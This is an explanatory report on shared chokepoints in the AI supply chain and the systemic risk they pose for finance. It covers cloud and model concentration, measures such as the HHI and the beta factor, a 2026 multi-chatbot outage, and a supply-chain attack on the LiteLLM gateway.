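# Shared Chokepoints in the AI Stack: Systemic Risk and Means of Oversight

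## What is a chokepoint in the AI stack?

The AI stack is the set of layers that make up an AI product: chips, cloud computing, data, models, connecting software and the application people use. Very few companies own every layer. Most buy or download the majority of what they need, and they often choose the same things, so products that look unrelated can depend on the same few parts. A chokepoint is a component or supplier that many deployments (AI systems in use by an organisation or its customers) depend on and cannot quickly replace. A fault at a chokepoint can affect many organisations at once, and so can a repair or a rule, which is why regulators have begun to take an interest.

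Dividing AI development among several organisations is fairly new. According to *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025), in early machine learning a single organisation, often a single researcher, would collect the data, train the model and test it. Open datasets and paid labelling services began to change this. General-purpose models sped up the change after 2022, because a business could adapt somebody else's model instead of training its own.

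### From a customer's question down to the chips

When a customer asks a bank's AI assistant about a transfer fee, the question first reaches the application. The application consists of the chat window, the bank's written instructions on what the assistant may discuss, and the checks on the customer's identity.

The software behind the window is an orchestration framework, which links models to data, tools and other models. It adds the bank's instructions to the question, fetches the relevant page of the price list and calls a model. If the bank uses models from several suppliers, a gateway (one kind of orchestration software) routes the request to one of the models. To get the record of the transfer, the framework calls a tool, in this case a program that looks up payments. Tools and assistants from different makers can work together if they follow a common protocol, which is an agreed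 format for requests and replies. A protocol registry is a directory where AI agents or their builders find such tools.

A tokenizer cuts text into units, often words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number. The base model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt or build products on, takes in those numbers and produces new ones, which the tokenizer turns back into text. Because the developer trained the model on one numbering, the bank cannot swap the tokenizer without changing the model.

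The model may run on its developer's servers, with the bank paying for use. Or it may be an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the bank can download and run without the developer's involvement. The bank would most likely download it from a model hub, a site for sharing models and datasets, and might then train it further on its own records. Even a modest product can involve several organisations. Hopkins and colleagues describe an app for transcribing and summarising doctors' visits that involves four, not counting any that supply the computing: one develops the base model, another adapts it, and two hospitals provide the data for the adaptation.

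The developer used training data earlier, to build the model. The computing happens now, usually in a data centre owned by a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft or Google, on chips designed for this kind of arithmetic. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the chain further back, through the chips' memory and packaging and the machines that print the chips, to electricity and refined minerals.

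The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, uses a shorter list of five layers in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025): hardware, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and user-facing applications. Tokenizers, orchestration frameworks and registries have no layer of their own, so an authority that surveys banks layer by layer could miss a piece of free software that nearly all of them run. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a stakeholder analysis, comes closer to covering them with a category for intermediaries that fit between data, models and infrastructure.

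### Share of deployments and time to replace

A component is a chokepoint if a large share of deployments depend on it and would need a long time to replace it. A model that one bank has trained for itself may take a year to replace, but it is not a chokepoint because only that bank depends on it. A component that everybody uses is not a chokepoint either if anybody can replace it in an afternoon.

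Some invented numbers show how far a large share can mislead. Suppose 60% of banks use the same gateway and could each install another within a day. Suppose 15% use a certain model, and that moving to a different one takes them three months of testing. Now let each component fail for thirty days. For any one bank the outage ends when the original comes back or the replacement is ready, whichever happens sooner. The loss, averaged over all banks, is therefore the share multiplied by the shorter of the two periods: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 days for the gateway, and 0.15 × 30 = 4.5 days for the model. The model has a quarter of the gateway's share and does more than seven times the damage. (Fast repair helps as well, and the FSB counts the recoverability of a service among its criteria.)

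Akimitsu makes the same point about measures of market concentration, which are informative when the market is defined by where substitution becomes hard and misleading when it is defined too broadly. The extreme case is gallium, which chipmakers need and which comes almost entirely from China. A rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to that input's share of total cost, so if gallium were a thousandth of the cost of a chip, doubling its price would add only a tenth of one percent. Without gallium, though, nobody can make the chip at any price. China has already restricted supply, putting gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banning sales to the United States in 2024.

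For the bank's assistant, time to replace depends mostly on the work of switching, rather than on finding another seller. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that applications built around one model's idiosyncrasies may be costly to move to another. Staff have to rewrite instructions, repeat tests and perhaps seek approval again. Financial authorities use "substitutability" for the wider question of whether others could provide the same service after a failure. A single bank's plan will not reveal that a rival supplier with room for one new customer may not have room for all of the failed supplier's customers at once.

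Nobody seems to know these replacement times with any confidence. The FSB recommends using estimates of switching costs and switching times as indicators, but it found little evidence that authorities were examining in depth how substitutable AI services are. Share is also hard to measure, since much dependence is indirect. Hopkins and colleagues point out that a component's builder generally knows its direct inputs but much less about what went into those inputs. The bank may know who developed its model but not which company labelled the developer's data.

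### One component or one company

Concentration can mean that many firms use the same thing, or that many firms buy from the same company. The two coincide less often than one might expect. Hopkins and colleagues draw the supply chain as a network of components, each labelled with its owner. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) draws it as a network of about 9,700 organisations, with links gathered from news articles, press releases and company blogs. The mapping started from 36 large model developers, so its coverage is best near them. In one entry, ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, uses OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft. A map of components would show ByteDance depending on an OpenAI model, while a map of contracts would show it depending on Microsoft.

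A cloud company may host a dozen unrelated models. A flaw in one of them affects that model's users, while a power failure in the data centre affects the users of all of them. The reverse happens when a thousand firms download the same open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The FSB is right that this reduces dependence on particular providers, since no outage or price rise at the developer can stop those copies. But any flaw in the model is present in every copy. A firm that switches from renting a model to downloading it therefore avoids the supplier's chokepoint but still depends on the same component.

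The distinction also determines whom a regulator can hold responsible. Designation is an official decision that names an organisation as critical and places special duties on it. In Britain, the finance ministry, HM Treasury, may designate a supplier to financial firms as a critical third party if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* requires ministers to consider how material the services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms the supplier serves. In July 2026, the government announced four designations in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. They name one company each from Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, such as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited.

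Each of those is a company that a regulator can contact. HM Treasury explains in *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) that it designates legal entities, not individual services, and that the process includes writing to the prospective third party to invite its views. A free library maintained by volunteers may have no legal entity to designate or contact. Some libraries do have a company or foundation behind them, but it may have no contract with any bank and no staff to carry out legal duties. The FSB observes that financial institutions have little recourse when an open-source library turns out to have a serious bug, and that pre-trained models often come without a formal contract too. A regulator can still place duties on the banks that use the library, which are already responsible for their own suppliers, but it would then have to supervise hundreds of users instead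 of one source.

### When a chokepoint is a systemic risk

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and the FSB defined systemic risk in *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system and could seriously harm the real economy. The shock may start outside finance, for example with a fault at an AI supplier, but the event is systemic only if it spills over significantly into the wider economy.

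The guidance uses three main criteria: size, substitutability and interconnectedness. Size is not enough by itself. Clearing houses, for example, matter because others rely on them for a specialised service that nobody else can immediately provide. The guidance also warns that small institutions can be collectively significant if they tend to fall into distress together. This fits shared AI components rather well, since a hundred small banks running one model could together be as significant as a single large bank.

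Most chokepoints will not meet this standard, at least for now. If the assistant stops answering questions about fees, customers can telephone instead. The failure would be more serious if the same model were approving payments. In a 2024 UK survey that the FSB cites, firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material, though the share may well have grown since.

Other documents use "systemic risk" more loosely or to mean something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists effects on the labour market and human autonomy under systemic risks. The EU AI Act's legal definition concerns risks from general-purpose AI models and does not require financial disruption.

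### Two claims about sharing

One claim is that sharing a component turns local faults into general ones. If every bank had built its own assistant, a defect in one would affect only that bank's customers. If the banks shared a component, the same defect would affect all of them, and they would all be looking for a replacement at once. Gambacorta and Shreeti, two economists at the BIS, add that firms relying on the same data and models may all react in the same way during a period of financial stress and make it worse. Evidence from older industries supports the general mechanism. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who found that natural disasters at suppliers imposed large losses on their customers, mainly where the input was specific and hard to substitute.

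The opposing view accepts most of this but holds that concentration makes oversight easier. If thousands of deployments depend on a few components, overseers can inspect, repair and enforce at those few points instead of visiting thousands of users. Akimitsu relays a similar argument from Sastry and colleagues (2024), who consider computing power unusually governable because authorities can detect it, count it and deny access to it, and because so few firms make the hardware. The British regime is based on a similar hope, and lets regulators gather information from a designated supplier, assess its resilience and make rules for it.

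The disagreement is narrower than it first looks, because sharing a component makes failures happen together without in itself raising their average number. Suppose a hundred banks each have an assistant with a 1% chance of serious failure in a given year. If the assistants are separate and fail independently, about one bank a year has a failure, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is below one in a million. If all hundred share one component with the same 1% chance, then in ninety-nine years out of a hundred no bank has a failure, and in the remaining year all of them do. The average is one failure a year in both cases.

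The amplification claim holds only if each bank's failure does more harm when many banks fail together than when they fail separately. That is plausible where customers would otherwise switch to a bank that still works, and less so where they can use the telephone instead. The oversight claim holds only if having one component to examine instead of a hundred lets supervisors and engineers reduce the 1% chance of failure. If they cut it to 0.1%, the average number of bank failures would fall tenfold, though in the rare year when the shared component failed, every bank would still be affected.

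The obvious evidence that a shared component amplifies faults is incidents in which seemingly unconnected deployments failed together, for longer than their users could tolerate. A long run of faults that stayed local, because users had configured things differently or switched in time, would be evidence against it. Evidence that the component is useful for oversight would be that inspectors find faults there before users suffer from them, that repairs there reach most deployments sooner than separate repairs would have, and that firms obey the rules rather than move to a component beyond the regulator's reach. The regulator's powers alone are not enough. A clean record also proves little by itself, since a supervised component may be reliable only because its makers were already careful. Checking this requires a comparison with similar components that nobody supervised.

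## Which components do most AI deployments share, and how concentrated are they?

Most AI deployments run in the data centres of a few cloud companies and call models from a few developers. Surveys of financial firms support both statements fairly well. Evidence on the other components is patchier. Researchers count downloads of open-weight models, and the main study of training data ends in 2023. For connecting software, downloads and listings are the easiest things to count, but they are poor indicators of what organisations run.

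The table maps the components. The replacement times are rough estimates from the work involved.

| Component | Who controls it | What a user must do to replace it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia and a few other designers; TSMC as manufacturer | Wait for another maker's chips and adapt software to them | Months to years |
| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Move data and systems to a rival with spare capacity | Months |
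| Rented base model | The developer, such as OpenAI | Rewrite instructions and repeat tests | Weeks to months |
| Open-weight base model | The user controls the copy, the developer any new version | The same, and redo any further training | Weeks to months |
| Tokenizer | The model's developer | Change the model or retrain part of it | As long as the model |
| Training dataset | Common Crawl and the groups that filter its data | Train or obtain another model | Months |
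| Model hub | Mainly Hugging Face | Use a mirror or a saved copy | Hours, if a copy exists |
| Gateway or orchestration framework | Start-ups, cloud companies and volunteers | Redirect requests, or rewrite the application | Days to months |
| Protocol | A foundation or company | Persuade makers of tools to change too | Months to years |
| Protocol registry | Whoever runs the directory | Point software at another directory | Days |

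### Cloud and chips

The clearest figures on cloud computing come from finance. In Britain, 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies answered a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The three largest suppliers of cloud and computing held 79% of the relationships that firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How autonomous are AI agents in UK finance?* (2026). In the Bank's 2024 report of the same name, the top three held 73%, though that figure covers cloud alone.

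The *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Garvey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the top three cloud providers serve more than 80% of the financial firms it surveyed worldwide, and Amazon Web Services alone serves 46%. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance ran the survey with partners including the BIS and the IMF. The similar-looking British figure is a share of relationships rather than firms, and the two measures can differ widely. Suppose ten banks each use one of the big three clouds and two small local ones. The big three then serve all ten banks but hold only ten of the thirty relationships. The share of firms is more useful for judging an outage because it shows how many firms might notice.

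Few of these firms buy AI chips themselves, but they depend on them through their cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all rent out Nvidia's chips. Each also designs its own, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of these chips, as well as Nvidia's, so a bank that spreads its work over two clouds still depends on TSMC. If TSMC stopped production, the installed chips would keep working, and the bank would be affected mainly when it wanted more computing than its cloud already had.

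### Third-party AI in British finance

The British survey also found that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms run on this infrastructure, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

The third-party share of highly material systems rose from 35% to 53%, which probably reflects a real increase in dependence on third parties for important work. Highly material systems fell from 16% of all systems in 2024 to about 7%, but their number still grew because firms now run many more systems. Even if their number had stayed level, the higher share would mean about 50% more third-party systems in this group. However, the Bank and the FCA warn that the survey's respondents and scope changed between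 the two years.

Percentages of systems also depend heavily on a few firms. The ten firms with the most systems accounted for 43% of the total, while almost half of all respondents reported ten systems or fewer. The 53% may therefore reflect the buying habits of some large institutions better than those of a typical British insurer.

Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about the ones they build. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of their third-party AI, against 77% for in-house systems, and 81% rely on supplier assurances and contract terms. A supplier's assurance is reasonable evidence that the supplier has tested its own product, but weaker evidence about the product's components, some of which the supplier may not know about either. A bank that cannot see inside two products cannot tell whether they contain the same component. Respondents seem uneasy about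 this, with 40% rating critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern now and 63% expecting to do so within three years.

A smaller group of 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, including its detailed questions on AI agents. All the answers describe only the firms that took part, not British finance as a whole, let alone AI deployments in general.

### Base models and their tokenizers

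For rented models, the global survey by Garvey and colleagues is more informative because it gives figures for each developer. Among the financial firms surveyed, 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In the British survey of 2024, the top three suppliers received only 44% of firms' mentions of model providers. This lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that British firms use a wider range of suppliers, because it is a share of mentions rather than of firms. If a hundred firms each name four suppliers, and 76 of them name OpenAI, OpenAI serves 76% of the firms but receives only 19% of the mentions.

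The four percentages in the global survey add up to 183, so many firms must use more than one developer. That protects them only if one model can replace another. A bank that uses OpenAI for customer service and Google for writing software depends on both and has no backup for either, at least until it has tested each model on the other's tasks.

Open-weight models have no customer list, so researchers estimate their use from activity on Hugging Face, the main model hub. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. By March 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads out of a little over two billion, or about 46%. Meta's Llama models had 476 million. Qwen's lead was larger among derivatives, which are models made by adapting another model. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives were adapted from a Qwen model.

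Qwen's share is smaller by other measures. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Qwen accounted for 49.9% of open-weight choices in scientific papers that used a single model family. On the gateway OpenRouter, DeepSeek had 31% of open-model traffic in January 2026 and Xiaomi had 27%, which leaves at most 42% for all other developers, including Qwen. Qwen's share is probably smaller there than in downloads because its downloads come largely from small models that people run themselves, while OpenRouter's customers rent large ones.

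Downloads are also a poor measure of deployments. Automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly, while a bank that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand machines adds only one download. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems but still trust the trends because the different sources mostly move together. That agreement seems to be fair evidence for the direction of change, but it is weak evidence that 46% or 69% of deployments would share a flaw in Qwen.

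Developers starting a new project appear to switch parent models without much trouble. Llama's share of new derivatives fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11% by February 2026. Products already built on Llama may be slower to switch, but this measure would miss them because it counts only new derivatives.

Tokenizers have no separate market. A developer usually uses one tokenizer for a whole generation of models, and people who adapt a model nearly always keep its tokenizer. Replacing it means retraining at least the numbers that the model stores for each vocabulary unit. A model family's share is therefore a rough guide to its tokenizer's share, though the real concentration could be higher because developers sometimes reuse another company's tokenizer in a new model.

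### Training datasets

The most widely shared dataset is probably Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a US non-profit of the same name maintains. It holds over 300 billion pages and adds three to five billion a month, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Nearly half of a month's pages are usually in English. The archive excludes anything behind a login, including much of social media.

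The best count of Common Crawl's use is now three years old. The Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* found that at least 64% of 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 had trained on the archive. The figure is a minimum because developers that did not disclose their data could not add to the total. Common Crawl supplied over 80% of the training text for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Many leading developers still do not publish their sources, which makes the count hard to update. However, Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, in an investigation quoted in *A Profile of Common Crawl*, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the archive's users.

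Developers rarely use the raw archive. Common Crawl says its data typically reaches models after third parties have filtered it, as Google did to make C4, a cleaned dataset taken from a single month's crawl. Two models trained on "Common Crawl" may therefore have rather different training data, but models trained on the same filtered version share the filter's mistakes as well as the archive's.

A dataset is more of a chokepoint for developers than for users. If Common Crawl closed, every existing model would keep working, and developers would still have their copies of past crawls. A defect in the data would be harder to fix, because removing its influence from a finished model usually means retraining it. The defect could be legal as well as technical. PPC Land's *common crawl supplies paywalled content to ai companies despite publisher objections* recounts Reisner's finding that the crawler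 collects full articles from news sites whose paywalls only take effect after the page has loaded. A court ruling against the use of those articles could affect many developers at once.

### Hubs, connecting software and protocols

Hugging Face, a private American company, hosts most of the open-weight models that people share publicly. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers two million of them. Hugging Face's share of deployments is harder to establish, because models also spread through other hubs, such as ModelScope in China, and cloud companies keep copies for their own customers. An outage at Hugging Face would stop new downloads and any software that downloads its model each time it starts, but it would not affect a bank that keeps the files on its own machines.

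The same company maintains transformers, a free library for loading and running models, which is the most common library on the hub. Orchestration frameworks, such as LangChain, and gateways, such as LiteLLM, sit above it in the stack. Anyone can install these without registering, and their makers can't reliably tell which installations serve customers. Download counts have the same flaw as they do for models, and it is probably worse here, because software firms rebuild their products automatically many times a day and may fetch every library each time. The operator of a gateway that runs as a service, such as OpenRouter, can measure its own traffic, but those figures don't show what fraction of the world's requests pass through it.

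A supervisor would want to know what share of working deployments run each framework, which public counters cannot measure. Banks could provide this information if someone asked them for an inventory of their software. A firm can often manage without its gateway for a while by sending requests directly to the model's developer, but a framework is harder to remove when programmers have written the whole application around it.

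Measuring the use of protocols poses the same problem. The best known is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to tools and later handed to a foundation. Counting the tools in a registry shows how many are available, but most of them may have few users. The protocol would be much harder to replace than any registry, since a firm that abandons it loses access to every tool whose maker has not also switched. Others can copy a registry's list, although whoever runs a popular registry may gain some power over what gets listed.

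### How the HHI works

Economists often summarize market shares in one number, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares. For four suppliers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the index is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight, so the biggest supplier, with four times the share of the smallest, adds sixteen times as much to the index. If the second and third suppliers merged, the index would rise to 0.42.

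Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same concentration. An index of 0.30, for example, corresponds to about 3.3 equal suppliers. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated above 0.18, which corresponds to fewer than six.

A top-three share alone does not determine the index. The three suppliers that account for 79% of British cloud relationships would contribute 0.21 to the index if their shares were equal, but 0.37 if one held 59% and the others 10% each.

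### Counting relationships in the news

Cen and colleagues applied the index to their map of organisations. To build it, they started from 36 model providers, including OpenAI, Alibaba, Nvidia and Hugging Face. For each month from November 2022 to October 2026, a program searched Google for each provider's name together with words such as "partnership" or "investment", and kept the leading results. A language model then read each article twice and recorded every pair of organisations it linked, the relationship's type and direction, and whether it was in force. The collection now holds over 13,000 documents. The researchers checked fifty of the extracted relationships by hand. They confirmed forty-five in full, could not check four, and found one with the wrong status.

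The measure of concentration includes only established ties between companies and counts each type of tie between two companies once for every month in which it appeared. The top 10% of the 3,677 companies held about 80% of the total. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) was 0.020 overall, 0.026 for data, 0.036 for models and 0.054 for computing and hardware. Models were therefore about as concentrated as a market of 28 equal-sized companies, and computing and hardware as a market of about 18.

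These numbers are based on counts of reported relationships, not market shares, so applying the merger guidelines to them would make AI hardware look like a fiercely competitive market. Each relationship is counted once for the buyer and once for the seller. A chipmaker with no rivals and a hundred customers would therefore hold only half of the total count, and the index would be about 0.25, when a true monopoly should score 1. The counts also aren't weighted by size, so a trial that earned a press release counts as much as a chip order worth billions. They also favor relationships that get press coverage. Journalists linked Microsoft and OpenAI in all 48 months, with an investment in 48 of them, a partnership in 47 and a supply relationship in 39, so this one pair may enter the count up to 134 times, while a bank's unpublicized contract with a small software firm may never enter it. Cen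 and colleagues expect that shares based on revenue would show higher concentration, and they are surely right about hardware.

The choice of the 36 starting companies has the opposite effect. The researchers ran monthly searches for each of them, while any other company appears only if an article found by those searches mentions it. The fifteen best-connected organisations in the results are all on the starting list or are parents of companies on it. They may really be the best connected, but the method would have favoured them anyway. The researchers take the figure for models, 28, being below 36 as a sign that the layer is concentrated and that their coverage is good. A sceptic could answer that a network grown from 36 names will tend to have roughly that many large members whatever the industry looks like.

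The data also do not establish that concentration is rising, although they are compatible with it. Cen and colleagues conclude that it is rising because the share of the top 10% and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, both drift upwards. But 1 divided by the HHI also drifts upwards, which indicates falling concentration. These measures can give opposite results when many small companies join. Suppose ten companies have ten ties each, and then ninety newcomers arrive with one tie each. The top 10% goes from one company with 10% of the ties to ten companies with 53%, while the HHI falls from 0.10 to 0.03. No company has become more dominant, and customers have ninety more suppliers.

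### Shared parts behind rival products

The map is more dependable for tracing particular links, because readers can check the article behind each one. Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data, has worked for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI offers its models through Google Cloud, although Google sells competing ones. Anthropic has had reported supply relationships with Google in 34 separate months. A bank could therefore buy its main model from one developer and its backup from a rival, and have both running in the same company's data centres.

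Models also share ancestors. On Hugging Face, a tag on each adapted model identifies its parent, which lets researchers assign derivatives to Qwen or Llama. A model can be several generations removed from the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reported that 7% of downloads went to models that had been through at least two rounds of adaptation. The card for such a model may name only its most recent parent.

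The tags don't record another kind of descent, in which one model helps make the training data for the next. For *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) built a program that reads a model's public papers, code and documentation, lists the models and datasets that went into it, then repeats the search for each one. They ran it on four unusually well-documented releases: Olmo 3 and DR Tulu from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, and SmolLM3 from Hugging Face. The program found 1,654 dependencies that a second AI system could confirm from the sources. Depending on the release, 75% to 82% of them came from outside the organisation that made the model, most often from OpenAI or Qwen.

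Only 28 of the 1,654 cases involved a model or checkpoint that started from another's parameters, which is the relationship the tags record. In 350 cases, the upstream component had generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data. This dependence can be indirect. For example, SmolLM3 trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages chosen by a small classifier, which had itself been trained on labels generated by a Llama model. SmolLM3's documentation does not mention Llama. Some chains were eight steps long, and some had been unknown to the models' own developers.

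These figures are a minimum, since the program can find only what developers have disclosed. They also come from four releases chosen for their openness. Developers of the most heavily used commercial models publish far less, so neither outsiders nor the banks that rely on a supplier's assurances can trace those models in this way.

This kind of dependence does not cause outages. Olmo 3 would work just as well if Alibaba withdrew every Qwen model. But flaws or biases may pass from one model to the next, and experiments are needed to show how often this leads supposedly separate models to make the same mistakes. Developers sometimes remove a dependency on purpose, usually because of a licence. Meta's licence for Llama 3 forbids using the model's output to improve other companies' language models, and Ai2 rebuilt some of its mathematics and programming data using Qwen models in place of the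 Llama models in the original recipes. This resolved the licence problem but extended the influence of Qwen, which had already helped to shape 167 of the models and datasets in the researchers' map, compared with 157 for Llama.

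## How does one fault in a shared component become many failures?

Sharing a component makes failures happen together without changing their average number. Suppose ten firms have AI systems that each have a 1% chance of serious failure in a given year. If their suppliers fail independently, the chance that all ten systems fail in the same year is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. If all ten firms use one supplier and fail only when it does, the chance is 1%.

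In most real arrangements, some failures are shared and others are independent. Firms with different suppliers may depend on the same cloud, and firms with the same supplier also make their own mistakes. Reliability engineers faced this problem in nuclear power stations, where a flood or a maintenance error could disable both a pump and its backup. They describe it with the beta factor (β), the fraction of a system's failures that have a common cause.

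If β is 0.1, a tenth of each firm's 1% annual chance of failure comes from a cause that hits all ten firms at once. This common cause has a 0.1% chance of striking each year, and each firm also has about a 0.9% chance of failing by itself. The chance of ten separate failures in one year is negligible (0.9% to the tenth power, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹), so the chance that all ten fail is almost exactly β × 1%, or 0.1%.

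| β | Chance that all ten fail | Chance that at least one fails | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10⁻²⁰ | 9.6% | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 0.1 |
| 1 (one shared supplier) | 1% | 1% | 0.1 |

Even a β of 0.01 makes total failure 10¹⁶ times more likely than it would be if failures were fully independent. No firm could detect this from its own records, because each firm still fails in one year out of a hundred. Estimating β requires incident reports from many firms that include dates and causes, and few firms publish them.

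Shared faults also make backups less reliable. A bank that keeps two models, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, might expect to lose both in 0.01% of years. If β is 0.1, it will lose both in about 0.11% of years, or about eleven times as often.

The simple version of β assumes that a common cause affects every user. Real faults usually affect only some users, so engineers also use models in which each user has a separate chance of being affected once the shared fault occurs. For AI components, that chance depends a good deal on whether the fault spreads through an outage, tampered software, a defect inherited from data or an earlier model, an update, or a decision to withdraw access.

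### Outages

When a shared service stops, so does every product that calls it and has no working backup. On the morning of 3 September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that such outages are common but rarely hit all three at once.

Claude's errors began at 9:26 a.m. New York time and ended at 12:16 p.m., according to Pulsetic's copy of Anthropic's status log, *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). Grok failed within minutes of Claude and stayed down for more than three and a half hours. OpenAI reported problems at 10:43 a.m. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, Ticong (2026) compared the companies' records and found that all three services had problems at once for 93 minutes. Some Gemini users also complained, but Google never reported an outage,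 according to 9to5Google.

It is still unclear whether this was a common-cause failure. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed its infrastructure. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. It also apologised to its "impacted compute partners" in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). So other companies depend on SpaceXAI's computing, and a failure at one data centre could in principle have taken down more than one chatbot. But SpaceXAI did not name the partners, and none of the three companies has linked its outage to the others.

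Coincidence is a serious possibility. If three services each have an outage on one day in ten, independently of one another, all three will have one on the same day about once in a thousand days. The near-simultaneous start of the Claude and Grok outages is harder to attribute to chance than OpenAI's failure 77 minutes later. Outages can also spread without a shared component, because people who cannot reach one chatbot try another and may overload it. OpenAI's explanation does not mention extra traffic, so it is only a guess that this happened here.

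Figures from early 2026 suggest that major disruptions at different developers seldom coincide. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, which summarises data from the company of that name, reports 51 days of marked disruption, of which Claude accounted for 39, Gemini for seven, Microsoft's Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Those counts add up to 51, so apparently no day counted against two services, unless Ookla assigned each day only to the worst-hit service. The lack of overlap would point to a low β between developers. The counts don't measure β among the customers of a single developer, which for outages must be close to 1.

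The outages on 3 September also affected products built on the chatbots' models. Cursor, an AI programming tool, confirmed an outage because Claude and Grok were down. Using models from two suppliers evidently didn't prevent it. Ticong points out that an application needs a way to switch models set up in advance, and recommends testing it by removing the main model from a task and seeing whether staff can finish with the backup.

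Central control helped with the repair. Each company fixed its own service, and customers regained access with little effort. OpenAI asked only that some users of Codex, its programming agent, pair their phones again. But customers could not speed up the repair. Outages at cloud companies, such as Google Cloud's in October 2026, follow the same pattern one layer lower in the stack.

### Tampered software

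Unlike an outage, which ends when the service returns, tampered software can do harm long after its removal, as users of the free gateway LiteLLM found in March 2026. Programmers install LiteLLM some 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public store for Python software.

The attack began with another shared component, a security scanner called Trivy. LiteLLM's makers used it to check their releases and always fetched its latest version. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, say they believe that a compromised copy of Trivy read the credentials for publishing new releases. It could do so because every step of their release process ran in the same environment. On 24 March the attackers used the stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM. On each machine they reached, these versions searched for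 passwords, cloud keys and other secrets, and sent them to the attackers.

Accounts differ on how long the exposure lasted. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts it at about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis from the day after the company first reported the malware, counted 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The download rates are similar, at roughly 1,000 and 800 a minute, so the accounts differ mainly on when the exposure ended. PyPI's figures are probably more reliable, because it carried out the quarantine and published later.

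Automated builds inflate the download count, though, so it does not equal the number of victims. One of the two versions ran its malicious code only if a program used LiteLLM's proxy server, while the other ran as soon as Python started, including during installation.

A firm's exposure depended largely on whether it had "pinned" LiteLLM, meaning that it asked for one fixed version instead of accepting the newest. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned. If each of ten firms independently had a 45% chance of taking the newest version, a malicious release would reach four or five of them on average, and all ten only about once in 3,000 attacks. By contrast, an outage at a shared supplier with no backup would hit all ten every time.

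This estimate is probably too optimistic, because firms don't choose their settings independently. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. A firm that newly installed one of those packages could receive LiteLLM without having chosen it. Shared settings can also protect firms. LiteLLM's makers distribute a ready-made copy of the gateway in which every dependency is fixed to a specific version, and they say that none of the customers running it were affected.

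The best-documented victim is Mercor, a start-up that recruits experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Cen and colleagues name it alongside Scale AI as a typical data supplier. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), Mercor was the first organisation to confirm that the attack had harmed it. Mercor told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. Nobody has published a list that would confirm this figure, and Mercor has some interest in presenting the breach as widespread.

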